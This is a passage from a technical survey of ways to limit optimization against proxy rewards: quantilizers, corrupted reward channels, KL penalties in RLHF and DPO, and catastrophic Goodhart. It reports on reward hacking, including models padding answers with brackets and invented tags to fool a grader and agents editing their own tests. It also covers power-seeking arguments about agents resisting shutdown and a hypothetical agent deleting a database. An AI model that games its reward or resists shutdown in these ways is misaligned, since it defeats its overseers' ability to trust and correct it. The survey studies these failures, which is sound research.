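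Kosoy had earlier shown how to approximate this policy to any accuracy in polynomial time, meaning that the computation time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) proved that the exact policy can also be computed in polynomial time. Caution therefore doesn't make the planning problem fundamentally harder. The method requires a complete list of states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the share of time the base policy spends in each. Each penalty must also belong to a single state. If visits are harmful only in combination, the description of a state must include enough history to reveal the combination.

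### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies agents that have no trusted base policy to start from. Some states report a false reward, and the agent cannot tell which. Without an assumption about how many states are corrupt, no agent can do well in general. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1 - r$, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and whatever true reward it gains in one, it misses in the other. Its worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

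Limiting the number of corrupt states makes progress possible, but it is not enough for an agent that reasons carefully about which rewards to believe. The agent still settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs, and that state may be corrupt. The quantilizer in the previous section did better by picking a high-reward state at random and staying in it.

Most tasks don't let an agent stay in one good state and keep collecting reward. The obvious extension is to choose at random among high-scoring policies, but Everitt and colleagues show why this can fail. If one corrupt state gives very high reward and there are many routes to it, most of the top policies may visit it. Choosing among whole plans was safer in the five-step example because the base distribution was trusted behaviour, which almost never included the harmful plan. Here the agent draws from all policies, and the ones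 that visit the corrupt state are common.

The paper's solution is to make the candidate policies depend on different states. The agent looks for groups of states that don't overlap, each of which can supply one policy with enough observed reward, and picks a policy with probability proportional to the size of its group. A policy that draws its reward evenly from twenty states is safer than one that depends on a single state, because one corrupt state can spoil only a twentieth of its reward. The guarantee weakens when the agent must spend much of its time travelling between rewards. The paper also describes the procedure as impractical because it involves estimating the value of every policy.

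The simpler agent did well in a small test. On a grid of 25 tiles, one corrupt tile appeared to pay 1 and really paid 0, while one, two or four goal tiles paid 0.9. Empty tiles paid 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs, for a standard reinforcement learning method (Q-learning) and for quantilizers with three reward thresholds $\delta$:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.8$ |
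|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The theory gives a threshold of 0.8 for this grid, assuming at least five tiles pass it. With four goal tiles, exactly five pass, including the corrupt one, and the quantilizer did well. With one goal tile, only two pass, and that threshold did worst. Results also varied a lot between runs, because an agent that commits to one randomly chosen tile either does well or gets almost nothing. The bound applies to the average, so it doesn't guarantee a good result to someone who runs the agent only once.

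### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with fewer bits?

One objection is that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a maximizer that can make only about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits' worth of choices, which is ten bits for $q = 1/1024$.

In a long list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in 1,024 belongs to the top 1/1,024. One will probably appear in the first few thousand entries, and giving its position takes only slightly more than ten bits. A maximizer limited to that many bits can therefore score about as well as the quantilizer. The reverse also holds if the base distribution consists of random computer programs, weighted towards short ones. Each ten-bit program then makes up roughly a thousandth of the distribution, so a quantilizer with a somewhat smaller $q$ scores at least as well as the best of those programs.

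According to the same objection, limiting an AI's output is an old idea that isn't reassuring, because a very short message can start a powerful search program on another computer.

But the equivalence is about scores, and two agents with the same score can pose very different risks. Suppose a ten-bit instruction launches an unrestricted optimizer, and this option scores highest. The limited maximizer chooses it every time. A quantilizer based on human behaviour seldom does, if people would very rarely launch one. But if the base distribution is random short programs, launching the optimizer may already have a probability of about a thousandth, and a quantilizer with $q = 1/1024$ could choose it every time too. The objection therefore holds for a quantilizer built on random programs but mostly fails for one built on cautious human behaviour.

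### Finding a safe base policy with enough variety

Human behaviour is the usual suggestion for a base policy, but it isn't obvious which distribution that means. A very accurate model of one person might predict a particular action with probability 99.9%, which leaves a 0.01-quantilizer almost nothing to select from. Even if all the other actions rank higher, their combined probability rises only from 0.1% to 10%, and the agent takes the predicted action the other 90% of the time. A less accurate model would spread its predictions more widely, but some of that spread would come from the model's mistakes and not from anything a person might do.

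A possible answer is to model the ideas a person might have had at the start. People often fail to try a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they saw a problem with it. A distribution over first ideas would be more varied than one over the person's actual behaviour, and would still consist of human plans. But it would also include plans the person would have rejected after an hour's thought, so its average hidden cost $k$ could be higher.

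Quantilizers also become risky when nearly all the high-scoring behaviour is harmful. The bound still holds, but a quantilizer with a small $q$ then chooses mostly from the harmful behaviour. Designers can sometimes prevent this by changing the task. For instance, they could ask for one paperclip, give no credit for more, and provide steel and simple tools. People know how to make a paperclip from these, so many safe plans should score close to the maximum, and a random choice among the top plans would probably be safe.

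### Power-seeking

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a more formal reason to worry about the base distribution. It considers two sets of outcomes, where the larger set contains $n$ copies of the smaller one. A copy is a part of the larger set that can be produced from the smaller set by swapping some outcomes for others, without changing the overall range of options. Suppose the base distribution is uniform over the options. Then, for any assignment of scores to outcomes, the ways of shuffling the scores that make a quantilizer favour the larger set outnumber those that make it favour the smaller set by at least $n$ to 1.

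The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man, with three possible outcomes: dying to a nearby ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A quantilizer with $q = 1/3$ takes the top-scoring outcome, which is a fruit in four assignments and death in two. At $q = 1$ it ignores the scores and still picks a fruit two times in three. Staying alive keeps more options open, so it is the better choice under most goals, and a random choice is also more likely to lead to it. Turner and Tadepalli argue that the same tendency could lead capable agents in the real world to resist shutdown and gather resources.

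The theorem is a result about the number of shuffled goals that lead to power-seeking, and it assumes a uniform base distribution. It doesn't show that a quantilizer with one particular goal will seek power. If power-seeking is very rare in the base policy, the $1/q$ cap keeps it unlikely however the scores are shuffled. But such a quantilizer is less flexible, and Turner and Tadepalli expect the most useful algorithms to be ones that designers can direct towards many different outcomes.

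The reply is weaker for everyday forms of power, because people routinely collect money, influence and allies, usually within limits. If one business plan in 200 involves pushing a competitor out of the market, a 0.01-quantilizer could choose such a plan half the time.

### Recent work

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have built a full-scale quantilizer, and newer related work is mostly theoretical. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) does not use quantilizers, but it studies a similar adjustable setting, which it calls optimization pressure. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the designers convey an astronomical number of bits about what they want. Such an agent would do better to ignore the proxy and settle for today's level of performance.

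With only a modest number of bits, an agent under tight enough constraints can still use the proxy to do better than today. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The quantilizer's guarantee followed the same pattern, rising and then falling as $q$ shrank. A designer would still need to find the right amount of optimization pressure. For a quantilizer, that means estimating $k$, including the contribution of disasters too rare to have appeared in the record.

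## KL penalties: the soft limit and its measured curve

Quantilizers remain mostly theoretical, but language model developers have used a related limit, the KL penalty, for years. It became standard in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is the proxy reward, and the base policy is usually the language model before this training.

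### The objective and its solution

Write $R(x)$ for the proxy reward of an answer $x$. Training with a KL penalty maximizes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = E_{\pi}[R(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The penalty weight $\beta$ is the price of one nat, in units of proxy reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the base policy, and a $\beta$ of zero removes the limit. For any $\beta$ above zero, the best policy is the base policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward:

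$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for proxy rewards that have an upper limit. Take any policy $\pi$ and write out its KL divergence from $p_\beta$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \frac{E_\pi[R(x)]}{\beta} + \ln Z.$$

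Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_\beta).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $p_\beta$, so $p_\beta$ is the unique best policy.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a program crashes, and the chatbot has three possible answers. The rewards and base probabilities here are invented:

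| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Base policy | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1 | 1 | 60% | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Detailed and correct | 2 | 2 | 39.9% | 63.6% | 11.8% |
| Long, confident and wrong | 4 | −4 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 87.9% |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy moves 0.14 nats from the base policy, mostly by shifting probability from the short answer to the detailed one, and the average true reward rises from 1.39 to 1.58. At $\beta = 0.25$ the policy moves 5.80 nats, and the average true reward falls to −3.28 because the policy now gives the wrong answer most of the time.

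The change is abrupt because $\beta$ is in an exponent. When one answer scores $g$ points more than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{g/\beta}$. The wrong answer scores 2 points more than the detailed one, so its odds relative to that answer rise by a factor of 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and about 3,000 at $\beta = 0.25$. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward.

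A KL penalty is a soft limit because a high enough score can outweigh the penalty for any increase in an answer's probability, whereas a quantilizer never makes an answer more than $1/q$ times as likely. If all proxy rewards lie within a range of width $W$, a KL penalty can't make any answer more than $e^{W/\beta}$ times as likely, but this bound grows quickly as $\beta$ falls. In the example, it is 20 at $\beta = 1$ and about 160,000 at $\beta = 0.25$.

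Designers can also maximize proxy reward within a *KL budget*, the most KL divergence they allow. This gives the same policies as the KL penalty. If another policy had the same divergence as $p_\beta$ and a higher expected reward, it would also have a higher $J_\beta$, which the proof rules out.

### Quantilizers and best-of-n on the same scale

A $q$-quantilizer multiplies the base policy's probability of each action it keeps by $1/q$. The log-ratio of the two probabilities is therefore $\ln(1/q)$ for every action it takes, and the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio, is also $\ln(1/q)$. For a 0.1-quantilizer, this is about 2.3 nats. The divergence is slightly lower if the quantilizer keeps only part of the probability of the last action on its list.

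For best-of-$n$, the formula given earlier, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the base policy. Researchers commonly treated it as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gave a counterexample. In it, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the reward model prefers the second. Even if best-of-$n$ always returned the second answer, the divergence would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, so it is at most that for any $n$. The formula gives 5.9 nats for $n = 1000$. The error is small when each answer is so rare that the $n$ samples are unlikely to include the same one twice, as with long pieces of text.

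The same paper derives the exact probabilities. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that a single draw from the base policy scores no higher than $x$, and $F^-(x)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-$n$ gives answer $x$ with probability

$$F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n \;\le\; n\,\bigl(F(x) - F^-(x)\bigr) = n\,\pi_0(x).$$

The right-hand side is the cap of $n$ from the discussion of quantilizers. Only rare answers near the top of the ranking come close to it.

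All three methods can now spend the same KL divergence. Suppose once more that proxy reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy, and set each method to use 1.40 nats, the amount for best-of-ten:

| Method | Setting | Average proxy reward | Largest increase in any answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | $q = 0.246$ | 0.877 | 4.1 times |
| Best-of-$n$ | $n = 10$ | 0.909 | 10 times |
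| KL penalty | $\beta = 0.090$ | 0.910 | 11.1 times |

The KL penalty gets the most proxy reward, as the proof guarantees, and best-of-ten gets almost as much. The quantilizer gets less, but its expected hidden cost could reach only 4.1 times the base policy's average in the worst case, compared with 11.1 times under the KL penalty. A KL budget therefore doesn't determine how much harm is possible, even in this well-behaved example.

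### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

The theory doesn't determine how true reward changes as a real language model moves away from its base policy. Measuring this directly would take a very large number of human judgements. In 2022 Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true reward. The large model labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized language models against the small reward models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$, and scored the results with the large one.

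The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-ten chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a true score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a true score of −0.34. Scores on single questions are noisy (a later choice for the riddle scored well again), but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

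Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Small changes to a policy increase KL divergence roughly with the square of their size, so $d$ behaves more like an ordinary distance. With true reward set to zero at the start, the fitted formulas are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast true reward rises at first and $b$ how strongly overoptimization pulls it back. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at $d = a/b$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

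With invented constants $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 samples. Losing all of the gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. The number of samples required therefore partly protects best-of-$n$ from over-optimization. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because each update starts from the last one and the divergence keeps growing as long as training runs.

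The best-of-$n$ formula was chosen using data up to $n = 1000$ and then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

With larger reward models, true reward fell later and less. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could fit the curves with $a$ fixed and only $b$ shrinking as the reward model grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The comparison covers only these two policy sizes.

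Retraining the reward model along the way should also help. Suppose the designers split a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and collect fresh comparisons before each one. If every stage follows the same curve, the final true reward is

$$k \cdot R_{\text{RL}}(d/k) = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k),$$

which is $b\,d \ln k$ more than a single stage would give. Gao and colleagues derived this from the formula and did not test it.

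### Why the penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, at several weights, it did not measurably change the true reward at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle at a smaller divergence.

Suppose a run without a penalty passes 10 nats of KL divergence at step 300 and keeps going, while a run with a penalty levels off at 10 nats. If both have the same true reward at 10 nats, the designers could have gotten the second result by stopping the first run at step 300. The penalty determines the KL divergence at which a run levels off, but it doesn't increase the true reward at a given divergence.

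The penalized runs achieved a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, as expected, since the exact solution maximizes proxy reward for any given divergence. But the true reward did not rise with it, so the extra proxy reward was apparently all error.

A penalty still has a practical advantage over a stopping rule, because leaving a run going after it has levelled off does no further damage. But designers need some outside measure of true reward to find the peak and choose $\beta$, just as they would to choose a stopping time.

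The paper warns that this finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings. The runs used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version. This slowed the drift from the base policy even when the explicit penalty was zero.

### Training directly on preferences

Some newer methods do without a separate reward model. The best known is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which starts from the exact solution and turns it around. If a policy $\pi$ is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

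$$R(x) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

The term with $Z$ is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. DPO uses the difference to predict which of two answers a person preferred, and adjusts the policy until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The KL penalty is built into the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that $\beta$ sets the balance between fitting the preferences and staying close to the base policy.

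In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that removing the reward model does not remove overoptimization. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

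All three methods produced a hump when the researchers plotted this win rate against KL divergence. Runs with looser limits often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest model started to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the hump is better established than its exact shape.

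The explanation differs from the one for RLHF because there is no separate reward model to exploit. The recorded comparisons cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and the loss hardly constrains the rest. Suppose the data contain one person who prefers answer A to B and another who prefers B to A. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B fits the data as well as possible, but so does a policy that gives A and B equal, negligible probabilities and almost always gives answer C, which nobody has judged. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to answers outside the data.

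### Reasoning models that drop the penalty

Since 2025 many developers have weakened or removed the KL penalty when training *reasoning models*, which reason at length in writing before they answer. The usual training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO originally included a KL penalty.

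*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes a large open-source run that left out the KL penalty. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for an earlier DeepSeek run that used the same base model and twice as many training steps. The result shows that a large run can work without the penalty, but not that dropping it helped, because the paper credits the gains over ordinary GRPO to other changes and never tests the penalty separately.

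*UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long outputs, follows DAPO in removing the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. *FG-ExPO* (2026) keeps the penalty but adjusts it during training, weakening it on batches of questions that the model mostly gets wrong and strengthening it on easy ones.

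This is workable because DAPO's reward is a rule that gives 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and −1 if it doesn't. A learned reward model becomes less reliable as the policy leaves the kind of text the reward model was trained on, but a rule that compares two numbers works the same way on any text.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a bound on the error in a policy's expected reward. The error is at most the reward model's typical error on its training data, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy concentrates on answers that were rare in those data. If a policy gives only answers from a region that made up 1% of the training data, in their original proportions, the factor is 10. A typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could then become 0.5. If the reward comes from a rule that makes no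 errors, the bound is zero, so moving far from the base policy does not create this particular risk.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran what amounts to a direct test. They trained two small models on school mathematics problems. In one version a rule checked the answers. In the other, a language model with access to the correct answer graded them from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each model solved (the last column is for a method described below):

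| Model and grader | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, language model | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, language model | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the penalty was useless or harmful. With the language model as grader, the larger model trained without a penalty ended up far worse than it started. Some models filled their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, and the grader wrongly gave these answers high marks.

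Rule-based rewards can also distort training, though less dramatically. On a harder set of problems, the researchers trained a model with a rule-based reward and no penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest questions and fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. How well a rule works also depends on how closely it matches the true reward. A rule that compares a number with a known solution is hard to cheat, but a coding agent rewarded for passing tests can cheat if it can edit them.

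### What a penalty adds when the reward is right or wrong

Even with a perfect rule, a small KL penalty can help preserve variety. If every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong one 0, all policies that are always correct get the same expected reward. One might keep the full variety of the base policy's correct answers, while another gives the same solution every time. Maximizing reward alone does not favor the first over the second.

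Dymetman shows that as the KL penalty's coefficient $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the base policy restricted to its correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. In his example, the base policy gives three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and is wrong the other half of the time. In the limit, the three probabilities become 20%, 44% and 36%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ would give the same distribution, whose KL divergence from the base policy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives the first answer is equally correct, but its divergence is 2.3 nats.

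Real networks can't represent this ideal policy exactly, and Dymetman argues that lowering $\beta$ then tends to push training towards a few correct answers. This fits reports from several groups that reasoning models are more likely than their base models to solve a problem on the first try, but sometimes solve fewer problems when both get many tries.

A penalty can also keep training stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that without one, GRPO collapsed on tasks where reward was rare, with errors increasing during training. However, that penalty measured distance from the policy that had produced the latest batch of answers, so it limited the speed of change, not the total distance. DAPO also keeps a limit on the speed of change, by clipping its updates.

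How developers compute the penalty also affects the result. They estimate KL divergence from sampled answers, and some common estimators give biased updates that push the model in a slightly wrong direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, keeping $\beta$ at 0.1 and computing the penalty in several ways. The versions with unbiased updates always did better than the biased one. DeepSeek-V3.2 includes a correction for the same problem. Faulty implementations may therefore explain some of the penalty's poor reputation, but they would not explain why it failed to help in the 2022 experiments, which used a different method.

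### Reference resets and gradient regularization

Two newer methods reach a higher true reward than a KL penalty does at any weight the researchers tried, so developers can do more than choose where to stop on the curve from 2022.

The first is the *reference reset*. Every so often, training replaces the base policy in the penalty with the current policy, so that the penalty starts again from zero. In the exact theory this achieves nothing new. The first stage multiplies each base probability by $e^{R(x)/\beta}$ and the second stage does so again, which gives

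$$\pi_0(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}\, e^{R(x)/\beta} = \pi_0(x)\, e^{2R(x)/\beta}$$

before dividing by the new total. Two stages at weight $\beta$ should therefore end in the same place as a single stage at $\beta/2$.

In practice they didn't. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and, like Gao and colleagues, used a large reward model as the ground truth. A 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62% of the time with a well-tuned fixed penalty and 78% of the time with resets. No weaker fixed penalty matched the result with resets. Resets also helped two of the other three models but made no real difference to the fourth, which already won 82% of the time.

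Since the two procedures have the same ideal solution, the difference must come from the path that training takes. The researchers explain it through the gradient, which measures how strongly the expected proxy reward responds to small changes in the model's weights. After each reset, the gradient jumped and then shrank as training settled, and the reward model's errors on the current answers shrank with it. The researchers argue that reward hacks often sit on narrow peaks, where an odd piece of formatting earns a high score that a slight change would lose, while good answers tend to sit on broader plateaus.

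*Gradient regularization* aims for the plateaus directly. It drops the KL penalty and instead subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. In tests on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano supplying the preferences and judging the results, the win rates against reference answers were:

| Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
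|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

All of these runs used early stopping, but those with a KL penalty still did clearly better than those without, so in this setting the penalty had a benefit beyond that of early stopping.

If the proxy reward is wrong over a broad region, gradient regularization may steer training towards that region, and the small gradient there would look reassuring. The researchers did not see this happen, but their models were small. The supporting theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models generate text from a fixed set of words and word fragments.

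*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) uses KL divergence only to estimate how much to distrust the reward model, and adjusts the reward accordingly. The best version of the method reached a peak true reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO.

### The penalty's role today

The KL penalty is still a reasonable default when a learned reward model or a language model does the grading. It takes little compute, and the collapse from 37.5% to 1.9% shows what can happen without any restraint. But better methods now exist, at least for small models.

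In reasoning runs, the penalty mostly no longer limits optimization. *Euston* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, uses a penalty weight of 0.001 with a reward of 0 or 1. The exact solution would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, so a base policy that was right once in a million tries would become right essentially every time. Such a penalty can help preserve variety, but how far the model moves depends mainly on how long training lasts. *Euston* acknowledges that the model has a lot of freedom to drift, so it treats its test of general abilities as essential.

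Developers choose these weights for performance, which is sensible for mathematics with known answers. The protection then comes from the accuracy of the reward. A team that uses the same settings on a task with a weaker check, such as grading essays or approving an agent's own tests, loses that protection and has almost no distance limit to replace it.

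## Why a small KL divergence can still permit bad behaviour

A KL limit can fail even when developers enforce it strictly. One reason is that KL divergence is an average, so a policy can stay within a small limit and still make one action hundreds of thousands of times as likely as under the base policy. Another is that the base policy is usually a learned imitation of people, and it assigns some probability to actions no person would take.

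### One huge ratio in a modest average

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers. Its base policy deletes the customer database in one task out of a million, and a flawed proxy reward gives deletion the highest score. Let $p$ be the base probability of deletion and $P$ its probability under a new policy. The cheapest way to reach $P$ is to scale down everything else evenly, which gives a KL divergence of

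$$P \ln\frac{P}{p} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-p}.$$

At $P = 0.763$ the first term is 10.34 and the second is −0.34, for a total of 10 nats. A budget of 10 nats therefore allows the agent to delete the database in about 76% of its tasks.

For a quantilizer with the same KL divergence, $1/q$ is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which caps the probability of deletion at 2.2%. The same comparison for other budgets gives:

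| KL divergence (nats) | Highest probability under a KL budget | Highest probability under a quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 100% |

The gap is widest when the KL budget is small, which is when designers might feel safest. KL divergence weights the log-ratio for deletion by how often the new policy deletes, so even a large increase adds little if deletion remains rare. An agent that deletes the database in 1% of its tasks, 10,000 times the base rate, has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the base policy.

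These are worst cases, which arise when one rare action scores higher than all others and the agent uses its whole KL budget to make that action more likely. An agent with many ordinary ways to raise its score would spread the budget more widely.

The proxy reward can cause this failure even if it looks accurate in testing. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) works through a model with one good answer and many rare bad ones. Suppose the bad answers have a combined base probability of 0.1%. Their true reward is −1 but an automated judge scores them +1, while the good answer gets 0 from both. On samples from the base policy, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. Training against this judge with a penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $e^{10}$, so the trained model gives a bad answer 96% of the time, at a KL divergence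 of 6.4 nats from the base policy.

Checking more samples from the base policy is a slow way to find the problem. If there are 100 different bad answers, the theorem implies that the trained model would probably still give bad answers most of the time after experts had labelled 71,000 base-policy samples. About 1,500 labels would be enough if the samples came from a better-chosen distribution. Envelope sampling builds such a distribution by starting from a model already optimized against the flawed judge and giving extra weight to its rarer answers. In tests on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with these samples reduced reward hacking, whereas correcting it with base-policy samples did not.

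### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL cost

The database example had a fixed reward. If errors in the proxy reward can be arbitrarily large, an agent can do better by getting a larger reward less often. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL divergence can then fall to almost zero while the average proxy reward grows without limit.

Their result depends on the *tail* of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of a score above $t$ falls as $t$ grows. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if this probability eventually exceeds $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. Power laws such as $1/t^3$ are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

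Suppose the proxy reward averages zero under the base policy and has a heavy tail. Pick a target $c$ and a high threshold $t$. Now raise the probability of scores above $t$ until it equals $c/t$, keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold the same. Scores above $t$ contribute at least $(c/t) \times t = c$ to the new average. If $F(t)$ is the base probability of a score above $t$, the KL divergence is at most roughly

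$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{F(t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, $\ln(1/F(t))$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence needed to reach an average proxy reward of $c$ goes to zero as the threshold $t$ rises. Because $c$ was arbitrary, the agent can reach any average proxy reward with a negligible KL divergence.

The table shows the cost of raising average proxy reward by about 10 or more, with a heavy tail of $1/t^3$ and with a light tail of $e^{-t}$:

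| Threshold $t$ | How often the agent exceeds it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

With the light-tailed distribution, aiming for a rarer and larger reward does not reduce the KL divergence needed for a given gain in average reward. With a normal distribution, whose tail is even lighter, the divergence needed keeps increasing as the reward gets rarer and larger.

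A low KL divergence does limit how much the average true reward can change, provided that the true reward is light-tailed. If it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, a policy at a KL divergence of $D$ can change its average by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. In the middle row of the table, this limit is 0.07, so the true reward hardly changes while the agent's proxy reward rises by 10 or more, or by a million with a different $c$. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

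The policy is no worse than the base policy partly because the true reward has a light tail, and in that case the name "catastrophic Goodhart" may seem too strong. If rare disasters give the true reward a heavy tail on the downside, the same construction can push its average down without limit, while the KL divergence again stays close to zero. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that presents the same results, writes that KL divergence basically does not restrict the average of anything heavy-tailed.

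The theorem also covers language models. A model builds its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts therefore corresponds to some policy for choosing tokens, with the same total KL divergence.

### Whether training would find such a policy

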